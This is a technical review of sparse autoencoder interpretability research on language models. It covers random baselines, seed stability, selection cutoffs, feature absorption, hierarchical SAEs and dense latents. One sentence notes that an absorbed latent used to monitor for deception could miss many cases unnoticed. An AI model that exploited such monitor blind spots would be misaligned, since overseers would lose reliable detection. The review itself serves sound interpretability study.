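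Deleting latents doesn't settle the question either. If a researcher removed the "kettle" latent, the later layers would lose the measurements of kettles, and the network would get the postage wrong only for kettles. The same would happen if the network had a separate mechanism for kettles.

A more informative intervention uses activations that the data never produce. Researchers could give the later layers the measurements of a parcel the shop has never sold, or activations halfway between those for a kettle and a bicycle. A network that calculates from measurements should still give a sensible price, but we have no reason to expect one from a network with a separate rule for each product. In a language model, researchers could set latents to unusual strengths and combinations, predict the output from the supposed mechanism, and compare the effects with those of equally large changes in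 other directions. Bushnaq and colleagues apply the same idea when they mask weights.

### Random dictionaries

Interventions need controls too, because a flexible enough method can make successful edits with poor latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE instead. The first of its three baselines left the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the encoder normally. The second left the encoder directions random and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. The third, a "soft-frozen" decoder, let the decoder directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

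The following results are for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

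Probing measures how accurately the single best latent, or the best five, can predict whether a text has some property, such as being about sport or in French. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, an edit might copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

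Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that existing metrics therefore can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. But across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. These tests used only three seeds each, so they could have missed real differences.

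The scale of the editing scores is also misleading. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others unchanged, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. In one run on Llama-3-8B, a random dictionary explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on the probing test. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE, so the metric hardly measures anything on that layer. In the table above, the random decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than doing nothing, while the fully trained SAE's 0.72 is much better.

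The soft-frozen decoder matches the fully trained SAE on editing, but its directions are not really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a feature's direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to r, so training can choose u to match it and reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. The typical value for a random direction is 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such a latent almost certainly can't point straight at a given feature, but it can still learn a good part of the feature's direction.

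There is some evidence that ordinary SAEs work in a similar way early in training. Korznikov and colleagues observed one JumpReLU autoencoder that reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting values. By the end of training, its explained variance had risen only to 0.86.

The interpretability test concerns only when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder, so it matters which part of the SAE is random. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for its descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one, but the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn. When the encoder directions were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

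Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic activations with known features. They combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and L0. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, every type of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7% to 9%.

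This was a hard test, because finding 20 active features among 3,200 takes about 101 dimensions by the earlier estimate, k log(N/k), ignoring constants. Still, it shows that an SAE can score reasonably well with the wrong latents even when the activations are sparse. Poor latents are therefore weak evidence against sparsity, just as good scores are weak evidence for it.

### Retraining from another seed

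If an SAE finds the network's own features, a second SAE trained from different random starting weights should find most of them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of such SAEs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared between two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% were shared with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

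Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of these had good descriptions, including a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

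In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2, and on average a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Their dictionaries were smaller and they compared only the decoder directions, so the 75% average isn't directly comparable with the lower figures.

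The stable latents, those that reappeared, also mattered more. GPT-2's predictions worsened much more when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted stable latents from the reconstruction than when they deleted four times as many unstable ones. They deleted more unstable latents because those are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

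Some of the instability may be due to the choice of basis. Unstable latents from different runs pointed in different directions but occupied much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, while the directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well, and each run learns a different one.

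The type of SAE also affects how many latents recur. At a similar L0, 81% of an L1 autoencoder's latents were stable, compared with 52% for TopK, but the L1 autoencoder explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Since the share of latents that recurs depends partly on the training method, we can't infer from it what share are real features.

Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable, even though the latents' descriptions could still score well. This is stronger evidence than any average interpretability score that SAEs find something the network has learned. The result is also a little surprising if random networks preserve the sparse structure of text, since different runs should then find the same structure. But stable latents need not be variables in the network's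 computation. In the postage example, every run could find the same latent for kettles.

An SAE can also score well on reconstruction and probing before most of its latents have stabilized. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With five million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B came close to the larger run on both metrics, but only 2% of its latents had a strict match in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

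### Cutoffs in the SAE

The point at which a latent switches on or off may not correspond to anything in the network, even when the latent itself does. With TopK, a latent whose encoder score is just below the cutoff gets an activation of zero. Researchers often use attribution graphs to estimate how latents in one layer affect those in the next. They compute these graphs from gradients and assume that the same latents stay selected.

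Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this assumption on five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each pair trained on two consecutive layers of a Pythia model. Zeroing a single latent changed which latents the next autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing a latent by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When zeroing a latent changed the selection, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

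Suppose, for example, that k = 1 and two latents, whose directions are at right angles, have scores of 0.50 and 0.49. An intervention in the previous layer lowers the first score by 0.02. The SAE now selects the second latent, so the first activation falls from 0.50 to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 0.49. The reconstruction moves by √(0.50² + 0.49²), or 0.70, although the network's own activation moves by only 0.02. The change in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out, must therefore cancel nearly all of the jump.

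Li proposed a corrected graph that predicts the new score of every latent and then selects the top k again. On one Pythia-70M pair, the correction reduced the median error in the predicted latent activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. If the network computed with the selected latents, predicting them better should also help predict what the network does.

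Li tested this on subject–verb agreement, using the same pair of SAEs. The task was to predict how much zeroing a latent would change the difference in logits between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Li inserted the predicted latent activations into the model and left the reconstruction error as it was before the intervention. The corrected graph had an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

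The corrected graph did worse because it predicted the jumps in the SAE's latents without the change in reconstruction error that cancels them. Across the five pairs, the latents that turned on or off typically implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the network's activations. This suggests that at least some of the sharp boundaries between "on" and "off" come from the SAE's selection rule. A boundary in the network itself should be visible in its activations or output, but adding the reconstruction error back largely removes these jumps.

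A comparison between types of SAE supports the same conclusion. On the same layers of a Pythia-70M model, the ordinary graph had a median error of 0.794 with TopK SAEs and 0.075 with ReLU SAEs. Latents in the ReLU pair also crossed zero after 69% of interventions, but they did so gradually and accounted for only about 5% of the squared change. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the SAEs. However, the network has its own nonlinear functions, and some of their boundaries could coincide with an SAE's cutoffs. Li's test of the model's output also covers only one task and one pair of SAEs.

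The cutoff also explains some of the disagreement between seeds. Li trained further SAEs from different seeds and rewrote the directions of one as sparse combinations of another's. This reproduced 85% of the squared size of an attribution graph using all the second SAE's latents, but only 47% using just the selected ones. Adding back the tenth of unselected latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, compared with 11% for a random tenth, so much of what had looked like a different mechanism was in latents that had narrowly missed selection.

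## Feature splitting, absorption and composed features

A cutoff can hide a latent that narrowly misses selection. Favoring few active latents also affects which latents an SAE learns. The effect is easiest to predict when one feature implies another or when features combine freely.

### Splitting and absorption

Two features are nested if one, the child, is present only when the other, the parent, is present too. For example, "short" is nested in "starts with S" because the word "short" starts with S.

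In feature splitting, one latent breaks into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. *Towards Monosemanticity* described an early case where a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three latents in a larger SAE. Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a small "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to find and together they cover the letter, so whether one latent would be better depends on what the researcher wants to know. Other cases look more wasteful. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) saw SAEs divide what seemed to be a single concept into many latents, and reproduced this in toy models.

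In feature absorption, the general latent still seems to mean the same thing, but it is inactive on some tokens where its feature is present. A more specific latent activates on those tokens instead, and its direction includes the general feature's direction. Unlike the narrower latents from a clean split, which have sensible descriptions, the general latent then has exceptions that nobody would guess from its description. Researchers usually describe a latent from the texts that activate it most, and those texts can't show where it wrongly stays at zero.

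Suppose "starts with S" is present on 100 tokens, and 20 of those tokens are "short". The two features have directions a and b, which are at right angles and have length one, and each feature has a strength of 1 when present. The activation vector is then a on 80 tokens and a + b on the other 20. Two dictionaries reproduce all of these vectors perfectly:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
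|---|---|---|
| Directions | a and b | a and (a + b)/√2 |
| On the 80 other tokens | First latent at 1 | First latent at 1 |
| On the 20 "short" tokens | Both latents at 1 | Second latent at √2 |
| Activations in total | 120 | 100 |
| L1 on a "short" token | 2 | 1.41 |
| L1 in total | 120 | 108.3 |

A penalty on either the number or the size of activations is lower for the second dictionary, whose first latent means "starts with S, unless the word is short". If the network's later layers read the direction a on all 100 tokens, the first dictionary is correct, but no term in the SAE's loss favours it.

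### The general proof

Chanin and colleagues prove that the same incentive exists for every intermediate degree of absorption. Let δ run from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The first latent reads the activation vector along a − δb and writes along a. The second reads along b and writes along b + δa. If only the parent is present, the latents are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is a. If both features are present, the latents are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

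(1 − δ)a + (b + δa) = a + b

The error is therefore zero for every δ. If p is the probability that both features are present and q the probability that only the parent is, the expected L1 is

p(2 − δ) + q

This falls steadily as δ increases, however rare the child is, as long as it sometimes occurs.

The proof lets the second direction grow longer than one, which makes L1 smaller than it would be in most SAEs. If both directions must have length one, the L1 on tokens with both features is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls continuously as δ rises from 0 to 1, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1. An L0 penalty doesn't drop until δ reaches 1, because both latents remain active until then. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption helps indirectly by freeing a place for another latent.

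Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE with four latents on data made from four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent, but still recovered the other two features correctly. The SAE had a latent for every feature, so too small a dictionary can't explain the absorption.

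Real features vary in strength, which makes complete absorption harder because one latent cannot represent two strengths. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength slightly, its latent stayed weakly active as a correction. The parent's latent had an activation of 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. They call this partial absorption. A weaker form appeared even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

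A strong penalty can also do the opposite and leave out the children. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this "absorption" too, although here the parent's direction survives. Suppose k children of the same parent are active together, each contributes a part of length α on top of the shared direction, and every active latent adds λ to the loss. Separate latents for the children add λk. The shared direction alone adds λ, plus a squared error of kα² if the children's own parts are at right angles to each other. The shared direction gives a lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1), the boundary that *HiPACE* derives. With two active children and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.5.

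### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letter of a word, a feature whose presence they could check on every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads the activations along one direction. They then looked for the SAE latent closest to the probe.

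These latents classified first letters worse than the probes did in every SAE. One SAE on layer 3 of the model (counting from 0) had a latent that was active on most words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction.

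An intervention confirmed that the model was using this contribution. Zeroing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, far more than zeroing any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues zeroed only the part of the latent outside the probe's direction, the effect almost disappeared. This is better evidence than the postage network's kettle latent could provide, because the probe's direction came from many different words and the model relied on that same direction to spell "short".

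Chanin and colleagues then counted such cases automatically. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the latents for that letter. They counted such a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the spelling pointed at least slightly towards the probe (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and had an effect at least one logit larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

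"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma-2-2B and others trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption. The metric's thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples, so the exact rates are somewhat arbitrary. They are probably too low, because the metric misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The metric also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention heads have already copied the first letter to a later position.

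*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The latents for a letter missed about half of the tokens that a linear probe could identify, because other latents had absorbed the letter. A researcher who used a latent with a similar absorption rate to monitor for deception could miss many cases without any warning.

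### Composed latents

Sparsity can also merge unrelated features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents uses two of them for a blue square, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination and use a single latent for the blue square. If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles, this reduces the L1 from 2 to 1.41. The L1 also falls in absorption, but here neither feature implies the other. A dictionary of combinations grows much faster, though. For 20 colours and 20 shapes, it needs 400 latents, compared with 40 if colours and shapes have separate latents.

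If SAEs composed latents like this, a larger dictionary would not necessarily be closer to the network's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs find "canonical units", meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacks. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing. They did this with eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and two on Gemma-2-2B. On GPT-2, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were below that threshold relative to the smallest,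 including one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents could be broken down further by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. The meta-SAE described each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions using about 4 of 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the last one if the Einstein latent had absorbed a first-letter feature.

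The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. For 1,000 latents, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse.

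Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is the right one and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. The evidence that latents share parts is good, but a meta-SAE has a sparsity constraint of its own, so it would describe any direction with a few meta-latents. Those descriptions also leave out nearly half of the variance. The quiz would also work if latents with related meanings pointed in similar directions, even if the network never handled "Germany" and "science" separately when processing text about Einstein.

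Peng and colleagues worked in the other direction, decomposing a small SAE's latents into those of a larger one. In an SAE with 4,096 latents on Google's Gemini embedding model, they found a latent that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They wrote its direction as a combination of latents from an SAE with 131,072 latents, where these topics had separate latents. Since the latents of a small SAE and a large one can each look like compounds of the other's, decomposing a latent into others is not enough to establish which set is more basic.

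This may be partly because L0 stayed between 35 and 44 at every size in the GPT-2 SAEs, while Peng and colleagues increased k from 32 to 128 as the dictionary grew. Composing features into single latents helps most when the dictionary is large and few latents are active. Training a meta-SAE on large GPT-2 dictionaries with a higher L0 would test this explanation.

### Fewer latents and shorter descriptions

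A composed latent lowers the L0 but doesn't necessarily shorten the description. Suppose exactly three of 1,000 latents are on for each input, all sets of three are equally likely, and we ignore how strongly each latent is active. There are about 166 million such sets, so specifying one takes log₂(166,167,000), or about 27 bits. An SAE with a separate latent for every set would have an L0 of 1 instead of 3, but specifying which latent is on would still take about 27 bits.

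The second dictionary is 166,000 times larger. In GPT-2 small, each direction is a list of 768 numbers. At one byte per number, the first dictionary would take less than a megabyte and the second about 128 gigabytes.

*Interpretability as Compression* therefore proposes choosing SAEs by description length instead of sparsity. Imagine sending a network's activations to someone else. You send the dictionary once and then, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, this takes at most about

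L0 × (B + log₂D)

bits per token. For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, that is 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly. At the other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper puts its cost at 13,993 bits per token, apparently by multiplying B and log₂D instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006, which is still more than the SAE needs.

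The comparison slightly favors the SAE, which leaves out 7% of the variance. The formula also ignores the size of the dictionary, because that size becomes small per token when spread over enough tokens. For a 128-gigabyte dictionary, this would take a very large number of tokens.

To find the SAE with the minimal description length (an MDL-SAE), one chooses an acceptable error and trains SAEs with different widths and L0 values that reach it. One then rounds their activations as coarsely as that error allows and keeps the SAE that needs the fewest bits. On images of handwritten digits, the selected SAE had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Wider and sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits from the training data, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. The result is appealing, but we have a clear idea of what a good part of a handwritten digit looks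 like, which we lack for language model activations.

Description length also gives a rule for when to use a composed latent. Two features that are each present on 10% of inputs can be represented by two latents, one per feature, or by three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three latents always have a lower L0, since at most one is active at a time. If the features are independent and each latent is encoded separately, the three latents need 0.95 bits per input and the two latents need 0.94, so the two latents are slightly better. If the features occur together on 8% of inputs, the three latents are better because they need only 0.69 bits, while the two latents still need 0.94.

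Nested features are harder to get right. Suppose the 100 tokens that start with S in the earlier example come from a text of 1,000 tokens. If we ignore strengths and encode each latent separately, the correct latents need 610 bits and the absorbed ones need 544, so an ordinary description-length criterion would also favour absorption. *Interpretability as Compression* suggests a code that uses the nesting. It first sends whether the token starts with S and, only if it does, whether it is "short". This takes 541 bits, and the paper notes that such a code is always at least slightly shorter than one with mutually exclusive latents. The advantage here is about half a per cent, so description length would only weakly favour the correct latents, and only if we knew in advance which features are nested.

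### Building in a hierarchy

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training objective instead. Bussmann and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 latents into five nested ones, consisting of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all of them. Each has to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, and the loss is the sum of the five errors:

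L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The loss also includes a small term to keep latents from going permanently inactive.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and the one for "short" is only in the larger ones. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary can't use the second latent. If the first latent is active, the squared error is 1, because b is missing. If it is inactive because of absorption, the error is 2. Absorption therefore increases the error in every dictionary that lacks the "short" latent. It doesn't add this error when two nested features end up in the same group.

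On Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, Matryoshka training reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. Each first letter was represented by one latent on average, instead of three. Dictionary directions overlapped less, which suggests fewer composed latents, and removing one concept did less damage to others. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, but in an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" or "Sue". A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and had a separate latent for each name.

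These improvements have modest drawbacks. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because absorption helps an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of latents.

However, the method arranges latents from general to specific whether or not the network does, so this order isn't evidence of a hierarchy in the network. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method isn't guaranteed to learn the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

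A Matryoshka SAE doesn't specify which latents belong together. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives latents a parent from an earlier layer of the dictionary and sets them to zero whenever that parent is inactive. A child therefore can't reduce its own parent's activation to zero. It can still weaken the parent, because the rule only requires the parent's activation to be above zero. It can also absorb features from latents other than its parent. During training, the method periodically moves permanently inactive children to parents where they could be useful.

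On GPT-2 small, with 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations more accurately. In the same comparison, the matching-pursuit autoencoder from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which chooses latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

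Many latents in Tree SAEs never activate, and some child latents have no real connection to their parents. For example, a latent for words like "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, so the two looked like parent and child based on their activations alone. Cao and colleagues therefore also use a probe to check whether both latents' directions point towards the child's concept. Tree SAEs had many more pairs that passed both the activation and direction tests than other SAEs did, although their training objective was designed to produce such pairs.

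In image models, absorption remains a problem even for SAEs designed to learn hierarchies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish hard absorption, in which the parent feature is inactive, from soft absorption, in which the parent weakens as the child strengthens. They found that both systematically damaged the hierarchies that current methods learn.

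### Allowing more active latents

A simpler fix is to relax the sparsity constraint. Peng and colleagues tracked latents for words starting with "a" across SAEs of increasing size on the Gemini model. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was still active on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in the other three groups, which had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general latent was again active on at least 93% of each group, and all four groups also had their own latents.

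The general latent returned in a larger SAE, but k had also risen from 32 to 128. When the researchers used the higher k in the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared. Too strict a limit on active latents, more than the size of the dictionary, seems to have caused the absorption.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough dictionary correctly identifies when each parent and child feature is active. This is compatible with the proof by Chanin and colleagues that sparsity favours absorption, because the two proofs rest on different assumptions. Peng and colleagues fix k at the true number of active features, so there is no reward for using fewer latents. They also allow the child to be stronger than its parent. If "short" had a strength of 1.5 and "starts with S" a strength of 1, the absorbed latent would add too much of the direction a, and the first latent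 would have to be −0.5 to correct it. Latents can't be negative, so complete absorption would cause an error. This error never occurs in the proof by Chanin and colleagues because both features always have the same strength.

These experiments used embedding models, and it isn't clear that residual streams behave the same way. Chanin and colleagues did find less absorption in Gemma-2-2B's SAEs at a higher L0, where the sparsity constraint is looser. The latents for first letters missed fewer words, but they also activated on more words that started with other letters.

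## Dense, multidimensional and nonlinear features

Absorption and composition can distort a dictionary even when every feature is a rarely active direction. Some features of language models don't fit that description. They may be active on a large share of tokens or need several dimensions, and a network can also store information in the size of an activation instead of its direction. All of these violate assumptions built into SAEs, but the computation could still be sparse, because the network could use only a few features at a time, including ones that SAEs handle badly.

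### Latents that are active much of the time

Despite the sparsity penalty, SAEs learn some dense latents, usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. These latents activate on texts with little obvious in common, and researchers have tried to eliminate such latents with extra penalties. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that many dense latents represent something the model uses. They mainly studied Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

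Most of the latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly the opposite encoder and decoder directions. SAE latents can't be negative, so representing a quantity v that can be positive or negative along a direction d takes two latents, one for ReLU(v) along d and the other for ReLU(−v) along −d. If v is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the rest, each latent is active on half of all tokens, but the two are never active together.

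To find out whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't eliminate dense latents.

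Dense latents therefore depend on something in a particular part of activation space, but not necessarily on dense features. If many sparse features share a small subspace and nearly every input activates at least one, an SAE might cover them all with a few dense latents, and removing the subspace would have the same effect. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind. They also note that dense latents are active together so often that they could span the right subspace without matching the directions the model uses.

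The roles of individual latents are better evidence. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted only as formatting. A model always needs a token's rough position in the sentence, for example to predict a full stop, so there is no reason for this information to be rare. Other dense latents, mostly in early layers, tend to be active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not on words like "the" and "in".

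In the SAE from layer 25, about 40% of dense latents lay partly along directions that have little direct effect on the scores for the next token. Removing one of these directions changed the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions much more than removing a random latent's direction did. Holding a normalisation step fixed made the change much smaller, so the model seems to control its confidence by using this direction to rescale the rest of the activation. Other latents of the same type had almost no effect on entropy. Another 20% of the dense latents raised or lowered the scores of next tokens starting with a particular letter.

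The middle layers contained pairs that seemed to track which of two topics a text was on. One pair switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent of a pair and asked a language model whether the continuation resembled passages that had activated that latent or its partner. For the most successful pairs, 2% to 5% of judgements were unclear when the passages came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These results fit a variable whose meaning depends on context, although a variable with a very general meaning that nobody has identified could produce the same pattern.

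More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Even if all were real features, they would be few, since the figures for layer 25 imply about a hundred dense latents out of 16,384. They would take up at most a hundred of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions, so each could have its own dimension and avoid interference. But each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they add at least ten active latents to the average token. These latents are compatible with the claim that few features are active at once, although they contradict the claim that every feature is rarely active.

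### A dense channel beside the SAE

An ordinary SAE has to describe dense variables with the same limited number of latents as everything else. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues) added a linear map alongside the SAE that compresses the activation into a few numbers and expands it again, with no sparsity constraint. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a map that compressed to 24 numbers reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. With this addition, both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also did better, at the same L0, at probing with a few latents and at removing one concept without disturbing others.

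The channel mostly learned the top principal components of the activations and a few dimensions with unusually large values. That is weak evidence about the model, because a linear channel trained to reduce squared error would learn the directions of greatest variance whether or not the model used them. Deng and colleagues therefore measured what happened when they removed different parts of the activation:

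| Removed | Next-token loss multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The part in the dense channel | 7.5 |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the channel | 2.9 |

Removing the channel's part also reduced accuracy at identifying an exam question's subject from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 latents related to those subjects barely changed it. The model depends on this part of the activation, and the sparse latents represent it redundantly.

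It is harder to judge how much information the channel contains, because removing a large, constantly present part of an activation can put a model into a state it never encountered in training. The resulting damage can be greater than the loss of information alone would cause. It is also surprising that the channel mattered so much more than the top 24 principal components, since the two subspaces are almost the same. Small differences in direction must have large effects here.

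If the result holds for other layers and models, it counts against the claim that everything in an activation is sparse. Activations could still be mostly sparse, since 24 dimensions are about 1% of the total. Temporal Feature Analysis also separates out a similarly low-dimensional part, though it may not be the same one.

### What SAEs fail to reconstruct

SAEs may also leave out dense structure. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows but seems to level off above zero, and they speculated that the remaining error has a denser structure than ordinary features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) trained a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending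 on the SAE.

The predictable part of the error may not be dense. If an SAE has no latent for a rare feature, the feature's whole contribution ends up in the error, and a linear map can recover it from the activation. Consistent with this, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. But some of it remained when Engels and colleagues extrapolated to even larger dictionaries. They took this as a sign that SAEs have trouble learning certain subspaces and suggested adding a low-rank dense channel, the kind that Deng and colleagues tested.

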